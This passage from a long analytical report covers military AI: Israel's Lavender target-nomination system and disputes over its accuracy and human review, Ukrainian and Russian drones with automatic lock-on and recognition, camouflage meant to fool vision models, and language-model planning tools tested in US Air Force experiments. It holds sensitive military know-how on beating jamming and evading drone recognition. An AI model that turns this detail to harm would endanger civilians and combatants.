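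Much of the Israeli reply is compatible with the officers' account. The officers also say that a person approved each target, so the statement that AI never selected targets independently doesn't show how carefully that person checked them. The IDF mostly describes what its directives require, whereas the officers describe what they did under pressure in the first weeks. Military organisations do not always follow their rules, so a rule requiring independent verification doesn't prove that anyone carried it out. Equally, an intelligence officer may not know what the planners and lawyers did afterwards.

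The accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender estimated how likely people were to be militants and whether officers could approve its nominations without examining other intelligence. The detailed testimony about scores and thresholds makes it more likely that Lavender produced such estimates than the IDF's denial suggests, though anonymous testimony cannot prove it. What officers had to examine before approving a nomination could have varied between units and weeks. The IDF could answer both questions by letting an independent examiner see the software, the time each reviewer spent on a record, the evidence they opened and the share of nominations they rejected.

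### What changed during the war

Abraham's sources said that in earlier operations the IDF used the designation "human target" only for senior commanders, and officers spent a long time confirming each one. After 7 October it extended the designation to all members of the military wings, including the most junior. This made the software's task different as well as larger. Intelligence services may have followed a brigade commander for years, but they may know a junior member only through a few phone calls and his place in a network, and his cousin or neighbour may have similar calls and connections.

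If Lavender used signs like those in the 2021 book, it would have treated changing phones and moving house as evidence that someone was a militant. In peacetime these habits might separate militants from their neighbours, but bombing and evacuation orders forced most of Gaza's population to move, and people lost phones or passed them to relatives. A model trained before the war would therefore have rated many civilians as more like militants. This change, known as distribution shift, would have made the early sample less informative even if the threshold stayed the same. Nobody has published a later sample that would show the size of the shift.

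Shared phones also caused mistakes that better scoring could not fix. Lavender might correctly link a number to a fighter who then gave the phone to his wife or a friend, and the software would misidentify the person now carrying it. One speaker in the film describes a strike, based on Lavender's analysis, that killed an elderly woman and her family. The Times of Israel notes that the film gives no date, place or second source for the strike.

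The pace of the campaign put pressure on the review of targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), the essay on which the Turkish summary is based, retells an exchange first reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, the military's chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets.

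By 10 November the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day. That was more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014, which makes the daily rate more than 2.9 times as high. Ynet quoted an intelligence officer who recalled constant demands for more targets. Ben Daniel, who opposes the war and calls it a genocide, credits AI with making the scale possible. The figures are consistent with that but don't prove it, because they don't separate targets that software nominated from those that analysts found by hand.

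The 2014 war ended after seven weeks, but the fighting in Gaza after 2023 continued far beyond the period in which staff had reportedly tested Lavender, so regular correction became more important. Project Maven's developers had analysts' corrections to use. In Gaza, however, TRT Haber, citing the essay, reports that when a strike killed someone the software had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, those records could not be used to identify Lavender's mistakes. The IDF replies that it assesses the aftermath of strikes, including unintended civilian harm, and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. Such reviews would help to correct Lavender only if reviewers also checked whether the intended target had been a militant.

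### Wrong targets and accepted deaths

If the software correctly identifies a militant and the army bombs his house while his family is there, the decision to bomb is not a software error. The officers told Abraham that the IDF systematically attacked marked people at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. They also said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior member and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

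Invented numbers can illustrate how much such a policy matters. Suppose aircraft strike 1,000 homes, and Lavender has marked the wrong man in 100 cases. Each strike kills the marked man and three other people, all of them civilians.

civilians killed = (1,000 × 3) + 100 = 3,100

Perfect identification would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 400 of those civilians. The other 2,700 would still die, because they were in the homes of real militants. A commander could save many of them by waiting until the militant left home, using a smaller bomb or calling off the strike, but even with better software the commander would still have to make those choices.

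The film similarly claims that the IDF permitted killing up to 20 civilians to target a junior operative, up to 200 for a senior commander and, in one case, about 500. The IDF rejects all of these claims. In *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026), it told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that the filmmakers had mistaken its thresholds for permission to kill a fixed number of people. It said the thresholds determine when a more senior commander must decide, and that this commander can refuse. It added that no threshold of 200 ever existed and that the real ones were "much lower", but did not disclose them.

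The distinction is real, and The Jewish Chronicle rightly points out that Western militaries routinely estimate civilian harm, partly to reduce it. But a threshold also determines how many expected deaths a lower-ranking commander may accept without asking anyone, so the numbers matter. The claim about 500 has the weakest support, because it comes from one speaker who gave no date or target, and no single strike in the war is known to have killed hundreds of people. The Times of Israel reports that senior IDF officials estimate two to three civilian deaths for every militant killed in the war as a whole. That ratio includes deaths from mistaken identity, accepted harm and every other cause, so nobody can calculate Lavender's error rate from it.

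The film also includes one speaker's account of a night when strikes on the homes of several Hamas company commanders killed their families but missed the commanders, who were out fighting. If that happened as described, the army had identified the right men but was wrong about where they were, so an audit of Lavender's accuracy would count those identifications as correct.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

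Under the laws of war, attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. When in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. None of these rules sets a minimum time for verifying a target or a maximum error rate.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the tools put Israeli forces at risk of violating these rules. In an interview by Kurz (2026), *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender does violate them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) contrasts critics' description of Lavender as a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine" with the IDF's description of it as "simply a database". Whether Lavender violates the rules depends on facts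 that remain in dispute. A list with 10% wrong names can be a lawful starting point if analysts then investigate each person, but it is very hard to defend if they only check whether the person is male.

The definition of a militant is also contested. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers that members of an armed group lose their protection as civilians only if they have a continuous fighting role. Some governments treat membership of the group's armed wing as enough. A reviewer therefore has to know which test applies. A Lavender score cannot show a person's role unless the developers built that distinction into the training data.

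A list's average accuracy is also the wrong evidence for judging a single target. In the invented table, the longest list is 70% correct overall, but someone who scores between 70 and 79 has only an even chance of being a militant. An officer who sees the name without the score, or knows only the average, can't tell how doubtful the identification is. To check it, the officer needs the evidence behind the score, a source that doesn't depend on the same phone data, enough time to compare the two, and the authority to reject the target.

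Defenders of quick review can argue that the law demands only what is feasible, and that a large war leaves less time for each decision. That is a good argument for a Patriot crew with a missile apparently one minute away. It is much weaker for a strike on a man at home with his family, because the attacker generally chooses when to strike. In those strikes, the shortage of time came largely from the number of targets commanders wanted.

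Ben Daniel argues that reviewing the legality of attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about the overall result when there are thousands of targets. He is right that individually approved strikes can add up to enormous harm. But the duty to verify also applies to the procedure. If commanders knew, as the officers claim, that about one name in ten was wrong, they had a reason to look for the mistakes before each strike. Checking that the target was male would have missed most of them.

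## Drones with automatic targeting in Ukraine

In Ukraine, targeting software often runs on board the weapon, on a computer small enough for a cheap drone. The most common of these weapons is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter with explosives attached. Its pilot uses live video from its camera to steer it into the target. Ukrainian firms built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024.

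According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Russia and Ukraine have both worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, Ukraine largely because Russian jamming kept its drones from reaching their targets. Trench Art reports that terminal guidance, in which software flies the final approach, spread widely on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. People use "autonomous targeting" to mean terminal guidance, but also two harder tasks: recognising a type of vehicle and searching an area for targets.

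### Lock-on, recognition and area search

With lock-on, a person chooses the target and the software flies the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes the process in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law makes a guidance module that costs about $50 to $100. When the pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then follows the truck while another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

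In each new frame, the software mainly has to find whatever looks most like the object it was following a fraction of a second earlier. It doesn't need to identify the object as a truck, because the pilot has already done that.

Recognition is harder because the software has to identify the object. A module from another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, sorts objects into classes that include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. It can do this only when the objects resemble its training images, and Project Maven had the same difficulty in snow. Even a correct label may not be enough to decide whether to attack, as with the vehicle at Barisha.

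Area search is also affected by base rates, because the more civilian vehicles there are for each military one, the larger the share of detections that are wrong. Suppose a drone patrols a road with 200 civilian vehicles and four military trucks, and its software finds 80% of the trucks and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles. It will flag about three trucks and two civilian vehicles, so nearly four in ten of its detections are wrong. A pilot who correctly identifies one truck and locks on to it avoids this problem.

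Ukraine's US-made Hornet drones seem to do at least part of this searching. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can send hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, describes a larger human role, in which an operator selects an object that the software may have flagged and the drone then completes the attack. A spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence innovation cluster, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. Both descriptions could be accurate if the drone searches and the operator approves what it finds, but the operator would then need a working radio link at that distance.

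Russia is moving in the same direction. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a Russian drone with a 2.9-kilogram warhead, which a pilot can also fly by hand over a mobile-phone network. (A loitering munition is a drone that can wait over an area before it attacks.)

In her 2025 study, Bondar wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. By 2026 she thought that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat, according to *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, a CSIS podcast about her later research. No public hit rate accompanies that claim. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russia's military places its own computer vision at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which measures progress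 in development rather than accuracy.

### Jamming in the last few hundred metres

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour takes 12 seconds to cross 300 metres, and without automatic guidance the pilot can lose control for that time, when steering matters most. If the pilot locks on to the target from 500 metres away, the software takes over before the drone comes within the jammer's range.

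Lock-on also helps where no one is jamming. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres, so the pilot is steering at a place the truck has already left. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Software on the drone avoids both problems because it reacts directly to the drone's camera.

Automatic targeting helps much less against long-range jamming, which can cut the link before the pilot has seen any target. One widely used guidance system, the VGI-9, has a separate cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming and the pilot can take over again. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, said that Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

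A drone's radio, like its vision software, can be badly suited to a new war. The American firm Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and in Ukraine in 2022 Russian jamming cut its communications and shortened its range. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years while developing a replacement.

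Pilots credit guidance with hits they could not have made by hand. One pilot, call sign Mex, said he would never have reached a target about 20 kilometres away without it, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, which describes the target as "what appeared to be a Russian tank". Such accounts explain why pilots want the software, but they don't include the missions on which it failed.

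### What the hit rates measure

The best-known hit rates come from Bondar's interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) adds a result from an official trial held under common rules in September 2026. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone firm Aero Center, gave Military Times a much less favorable figure in March 2026.

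| Result | Who supplied it | Conditions | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | Frontline operators, to CSIS | Most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | A successful mission, not defined further |
| 30–50% | The same operators | Highly skilled pilots | The same |
| Rise from about 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS, from its interviews | With autonomous navigation, otherwise unspecified | A strike within a "reasonable radius" |
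| Six of seven firms passed | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Moving, lightly armoured vehicle, acquired from at least 500 metres | At least two hits in up to three attempts |
| Less than half of targets | Matviyuk, to Military Times | Camouflaged targets | Automatic targeting "captures" the target |

Bondar's study describes 70–80% as three to four times the old rate, although the midpoints of the two ranges imply five times. The interviews include no counts of launches or hits, and some interviewees sell guidance systems. The systems were also rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. If the best units got them first, or used them mainly on easy targets, the comparison overstates the software's effect.

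It is also unclear whether the two rates have the same starting point. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones and loses 40 to jamming, breakdowns or failed searches before the pilots can lock on. If 45 of the other 60 hit their targets, the hit rate is 75% per lock-on but 45% per launch. A manufacturer has good reason to quote the 75% figure, but a commander planning how many drones to send needs the 45% figure.

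A strike may also count as a success even if the tank keeps moving after the explosion. This is because a "reasonable radius" in the study means that the drone will probably hit a tank or trench, though not necessarily at its weakest point.

Bondar also reports that a unit with guidance may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The hit rates alone would produce these figures, so they are not separate evidence. At a 12% hit rate, a unit needs about eight drones on average for each hit (1 ÷ 0.12), and at 75% it needs about 1.3.

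The 2026 trial is better evidence because the ministry published the rules. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire the vehicle and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) says the drone had to lock on by itself, which suggests the software may have done some of the finding as well as the steering. Finding the vehicle would be fairly easy with few other vehicles nearby.

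Three attempts per firm can't establish a precise hit rate, however. If a system hits with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of passing = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

A system that hits 50% of the time would pass the trial 50% of the time, and one that hits 75% of the time would pass 84% of the time. Six of the seven firms passed, which is about what a 75% hit rate would produce, but a true hit rate of 60% or 90% could easily give the same result. The trial supports the claim that lock-on works well against a moving vehicle, but its published rules do not include jamming, camouflage, decoys or bad weather.

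The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine tested drones against jamming in a different trial. Eight manufacturers flew a new type of FPV drone up to 25 kilometres against various kinds of electronic warfare, according to the ministry's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*. Some models completed the full cycle, but the ministry gave no hit rates.

It also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026. The same increase would occur if the army used ten times as many guided drones with an unchanged hit rate, so it is good evidence that units are adopting the software quickly, but not that the hit rate has improved.

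### Why Matviyuk's figure is so much lower

Matviyuk said that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because "they are all still camouflaged". He seems to be describing recall, so his estimate can be consistent with the figure of 70–80%, which describes what happens once a drone is on its way to a target.

If software finds 45 of 100 camouflaged vehicles within range, and guided drones hit 75% of the vehicles they attack, the unit hits about 34. If human pilots find 80 of the vehicles and leave only the final approach to the software (lock-on), the unit hits 60. The 45 and the 80 are invented for this example. An army could therefore gain a lot from lock-on even while its recognition software still missed most of the vehicles within range.

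Like Bondar's interviewees, Matviyuk gave no counts, and "capture" could mean finding a target or locking on to it. But he makes and uses semi-autonomous drones, so he had little to gain from understating what they can do.

He thinks automatic targeting suits "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Ukraine's experience early in the war fits this view. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, which later joined the defence ministry's Delta project, trained models on video from fixed cameras beside main roads, where Russian equipment was moving in large numbers and in plain sight. When the Russians withdrew from the north and the front settled, this free movement stopped in most areas and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared from every angle and at many sizes.

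Massed forces also raise the base rate of military targets, because most vehicles in an armoured column are military. That advantage disappears if civilians are fleeing along the same road.

### Weather, cameras and decoys

Fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce the contrast between a vehicle and its background. A pilot who can still see the vehicle may lock on to it, but the software can lose the target if fog hides it for too long. Recognition usually fails before tracking does because it depends on details such as the shape of a turret. Thermal cameras help at night by detecting heat, although CSIS notes that bad weather can weaken infrared sensors too.

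The season changes how both the background and the targets look. Bare trees hide less than trees in leaf, and snow can cover the edges and colours that a model learned to recognise. The Avengers team therefore told the people labelling its training images to take the season into account. It also kept a separate set of test images, including tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. A model that detects tanks well only in open fields should score clearly lower on that set.

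Cheap cameras limit the distance at which software can recognise objects. At one kilometre, a camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide covers about two kilometres from side to side, so a seven-metre truck is about two pixels long. At 300 metres, the truck is seven or eight pixels long. No software can reliably tell a truck from a bus with two pixels, and even eight are few. A zoom lens or a sharper camera helps, but it raises the price of a weapon that is used only once. Many crews still use low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap and reliable.

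Locking on from farther away reduces the risk of jamming but gives the pilot a worse view of the target. Bondar's study reports that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. Those ranges would give a pilot more room to stay clear of local jammers, but the software is not necessarily as accurate at longer distances.

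Both armies also put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. A drone that has locked on to an inflatable tank will follow it just as it would a real one, and a crew that sees only an explosion may record a hit. The study says AI can spot decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists them among the most pressing problems for target recognition. These claims are hard to reconcile, and Matviyuk's experience supports the second, at least for camouflage.

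### Drift caused by an opponent

Pictures of Russian military trucks painted with bold white stripes appeared in June 2026. Ukrainian drones had been attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, and the stripes were apparently an attempt to confuse the drones' software. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI-enabled drones* describes white paint over the usual dark green, even on the wheels and tyres. Navies painted warships in similar "dazzle" patterns in the First World War.

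Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that stripes push a truck "out of distribution". In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), he adds that a model may fail to identify a striped truck because its training data is unlikely to include any. A person can recognise one at once.

This is drift caused by an opponent. The software has not changed and the trucks work as before, but the Russians have changed the feature the software relied on. Unlike the weather, which also changes camera images, an enemy responds to the software's successes and will tend to look for a weakness in whichever model is doing the most damage.

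Humphreys said developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain the software, after which the Russians could change the pattern. They may already have done so, since later pictures show a truck with swirls instead of stripes. Brave1's spokesman said that Russia is "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine is continuously adapting, but he gave no details.

The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to train its model. It then updates all the listening stations remotely. But the sound of an engine is harder for an enemy to change than the look of a truck, which a crew can repaint in a day or so.

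A simple calculation shows why the speed of updates matters. Suppose a model finds 80% of trucks when it is up to date but only 40% of those with a new pattern, and all the trucks change pattern at once. Then:

average recall = 80% − 40% × (days needed to retrain ÷ days between new patterns)

If retraining takes a week, average recall is about 71% when the pattern changes every 30 days and 52% when it changes every ten. When it changes every seven days, each update arrives just as it goes out of date, and recall stays at 40%. These recall figures are invented, and no one has published a measured drop for the striped trucks. A real army can't repaint every truck overnight, and a model that has learned many patterns may eventually rely less on paint. Still, a developer who halves the retraining time can recover much of the lost recall without improving the model's performance on known vehicles.

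Ukraine's developers try to keep up by training small models for particular cameras or tasks, which they can update faster than one large model. Avengers found that the small models were also more accurate on drone footage. But a unit may then need a model suited to both its camera and its part of the front.

Paint is less effective against lock-on, because the pilot recognises the truck and the software only has to follow it. Older tricks had the same weakness. In 2023 Russia put tyres on the wings of parked aircraft, and Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said this made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. A person would still recognise the plane in the same picture.

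### What is left for the pilot to do

Flying an FPV drone by hand takes a lot of practice because the pilot has to control its tilt, turn and thrust at once. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. ZIR System says a day is enough to learn the basic principles of its system.

Guidance should help weak pilots most. If every pilot reaches a 70–80% success rate, a typical pilot who started at 10–15% improves by a factor of 4.7 to 8, while a highly skilled pilot who started at 30–50% improves by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. An army short of experienced pilots can use more of its soldiers as pilots, and a tired pilot is less likely to spoil the final approach. Bondar's interviewees describe fatigue and stress as serious problems, but she does not compare hit rates for rested and exhausted pilots using the same equipment.

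With lock-on, the pilot still has to tell a military truck from a civilian one in grainy video and recognise decoys. Half an hour is enough to learn to use a switch, but not to learn those skills. Hawley argues that when automation removed routine work from Patriot crews, the Army wrongly concluded that operators needed less training. The same argument applies to drone pilots.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to attack to a person. Matviyuk said the operator always commands the direct impact "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow", but he supports using people "less and less" for the rest of the pilot's job.

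One reason for this caution is that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop a fault on the way and threaten civilians or friendly troops, as an expert warned in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. He expects operators to remain necessary for at least the medium term, if only to guide a drone to the right area before it begins to search. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses must not mistake school buses for them. Making software tolerate more variation in a truck's appearance is the best defence against new paint, but the software may then mistake more civilian trucks for military ones.

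However, "the final decision" can mean different things. With lock-on, the pilot makes it when flipping the switch. The VGI-9 lets the pilot make small corrections afterwards, but only while the link works. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on at 500 metres takes 20 seconds to arrive. If jamming has cut the link and a family car pulls up beside the target five seconds after lock-on, nobody can call off the attack.

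Military units will decide when to use automatic guidance, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль*. It reports that drones built to intercept Russia's Shahed attack drones also increasingly rely on this guidance. After the operator locks onto a target, the interceptor continues toward it through bad weather or jamming. A mistaken lock-on in the air is less likely to kill a civilian than one on a busy road, because few civilians fly over Ukraine.

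The Hornet's attack procedure could also let one operator oversee several drones at once, which would leave less time to review each target, as happens in a targeting cell. If five drones each find a possible target in the same minute, the operator has 12 seconds to review each one.

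## Language models and planning tools in staff work

Military headquarters also use AI to answer questions about manuals, condense reports and draft plans. Much of the newer software relies on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore write fluently on almost any subject. In March 2025 the Pentagon commissioned Thunderforge, a prototype for drafting operations plans and testing them in simulated battles, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. Language models also help analyse intelligence in the Maven Smart System.

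Mistakes are much easier to catch in some staff tasks than in others. The model's prose is little help in spotting them, because a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one.

### Which answers a staff can check

An officer can check a model's answer about a radar's operating frequency against the radar's manual. A summary is harder to check, because comparing each sentence with the source reports doesn't reveal what was left out. If a model summarizes 50 reports and omits the only one that mentions a minefield, every sentence may still be accurate. The officer can find the omission only by reading the 50 reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

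Matching a weapon to a target mostly involves questions with definite answers, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel and whether the weapon's sensor can see through the cloud. Choosing between two weapons that would both work takes some judgement, since one may be scarce and the other more dangerous to people nearby.

A course of action is one of the plans a staff prepares for a commander to choose from. Reviewers can check whether it is workable by looking at distances, timings and supplies, but they can't establish whether it is the best plan because nobody will carry out the alternatives.

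Every plan also depends on a prediction about the enemy. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a design for the South Korean military in which software would study the terrain, assess the enemy's capabilities, predict the enemy's likely actions and write plans accordingly. A plan can pass every check of fuel and range and still rest on a wrong prediction, and they warn that such a plan can fail and put troops at greater risk.

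Even in hindsight, it may be unclear whether a prediction was right. Suppose a model predicts an attack in the north, the commander reinforces the north and no attack comes. The model may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have deterred the enemy. Pfaff calls this kind of question a mystery rather than a puzzle.

### Looking up facts on a disconnected network

Some intelligence units work on networks with no outside connection, so they can use only models that run on their own machines. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a locally run assistant for Brazilian Air Force image analysts, who use a technical manual to identify radars and antennas.

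In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first cuts the manual into overlapping passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts it the same way and finds the 20 passages with the closest numbers. A slower program then compares each of these passages directly with the question and keeps no more than five. The language model writes its answer from those passages and cites them, so the analyst can check the answer against the manual.

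Dantas and colleagues tested this with ten multiple-choice questions on electromagnetic waves and antennas. Four analysts answered them using the manual and no AI. Three models running on a laptop then answered the same questions, once giving only the letter of the answer and once adding a two-to-four-line justification.

| Who took the test | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
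| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B), letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B), with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), with justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), letter only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), with justification | 5 | 7.4 |

Qwen scored 8 out of 10, the same as the lowest-scoring of the four human analysts. The other three got everything right, though the paper's abstract describes 8 out of 10 as the human score. The abstract also compares Qwen's time of 7.1 minutes with a human average of 26.5, but Qwen was that fast only when it gave no reasons, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for checking its work. When it gave reasons, it took five minutes longer than the analyst who got the same score.

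Ten questions are too few for a precise comparison. A model that scores 8 out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The test also didn't cover summarising or recognising a radar in a picture, and the analysts didn't use the assistant. Analysts using the assistant might do better than either does alone, and Dantas and colleagues plan to test that next. One reason to try it is that the analysts rated the mental demand of writing a target report by hand at 6 out of 7.

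Much of the delay came from the laptop, whose graphics card had only 8 gigabytes of memory. The two larger models did not fit, so the machine had to keep moving data back and forth. A military with more money can avoid this limit by running large commercial models inside its own classified data centres, as the United States has done with Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. Whatever hardware it runs on, a disconnected assistant will cite the old edition of a manual until somebody brings in the new one.

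### The DASH experiments

The best public evidence on weapon matching and planning comes from a US Air Force series, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers typically spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools with air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft during an operation. The battle managers then use the tools in simulated battles.

The DASH-1 experiment in April 2025 dealt with deciding what to do about an object on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part, according to the release reprinted by MilitarySpot. American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of their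 improvement could therefore have come from practice.

In July 2025, DASH-2 turned to choosing the best available weapon for each target. Six companies and the Air Force's own programmers built tools that ranked the options, including aircraft, Army missile batteries and Navy destroyers.

DASH-3 followed in September and required complete courses of action. Seven teams supplied tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The tasks included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base was damaged and protecting a Navy vessel that was adrift.

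A larger event in May 2026, MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), linked tools that identified objects, tools that matched weapons or other capabilities to those objects, and tools that wrote courses of action. The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026.

| Experiment | Speed with AI | Number of options | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | No share published; error rate similar to people's |
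| DASH-2 | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | More than 6,000 for about 20 problems in an hour, from each of two tools | About 70% for one tool; error rate similar to people's |
| DASH-3 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Not published | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | Not published | Not published |
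| DASH, July 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The official figures for DASH-2 and DASH-3 come from Air Force public affairs. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* covers DASH-2, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* covers DASH-3. The MASH account comes from an Air Force captain quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

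### How 97% fits with plans that would not work

In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the DASH experiments, told reporters that the machines' plans in DASH-2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". In January 2026 the Air Force announced that the best tool's plans in DASH-3 were 97% viable and tactically valid.

The 70% came from one DASH-2 tool that had an identifiable fault, and the 97% came from the best tool in DASH-3, which set a different task, so the two figures do not show that the tools improved in the two months between them. The results of the other DASH-3 tools are not public. The top score in a group is also likely to overstate that tool's reliability, because it may partly reflect luck. If seven tools each wrote 30 plans and all were really 90% reliable, there would be about a three-in-four chance that at least one scored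 97% or better.

The test conditions explain a good deal of the gap between 97% and 48%, which is too large to be plausibly due to luck alone. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, gave them an hour and put them under a lot of pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of documents, including spreadsheets of weapons and their chances of success, but the people often forgot or misremembered the contents. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its software could use.

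DASH-3 therefore compared a tool that had well-prepared data with people doing an unfamiliar job in a hurry. That is a fair test for a crisis that catches a staff unprepared, but it probably exaggerates the tool's advantage over people who plan ordinary airstrikes every week.

A tool described as "on par with human error" can still be wrong often if people often get the task wrong. People got fewer than half their plans right in DASH-3. DASH-2 has no published human score, but its battle managers also had to use weapons they didn't know.

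General Claude's example of a bad plan was one in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Ohlund reported no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, in DASH-3. Both statements can be true, since a plan can name a real weapon and a real target, with every number correct, and still be unsuitable for the weather.

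DASH-3 may not have tested for that mistake. Its simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added some effects by hand, such as announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool can respond correctly to a closed airfield without taking into account which sensors work in cloud.

Henley reports that a single change to one DASH-2 algorithm would have raised the tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is encouraging, because it means that one fault, which programmers could fix, caused most of the errors. But it also means the tool repeated the same mistake in plan after plan. A commander who receives ten options that all ignore the cloud has much less choice than ten sound options would give, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

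### How much time the tools save

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the DASH-2 tools were 400 times faster than people, taking 0.8 seconds per option compared with the staff's 320. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund put the gain in the same experiment at only sixteenfold.

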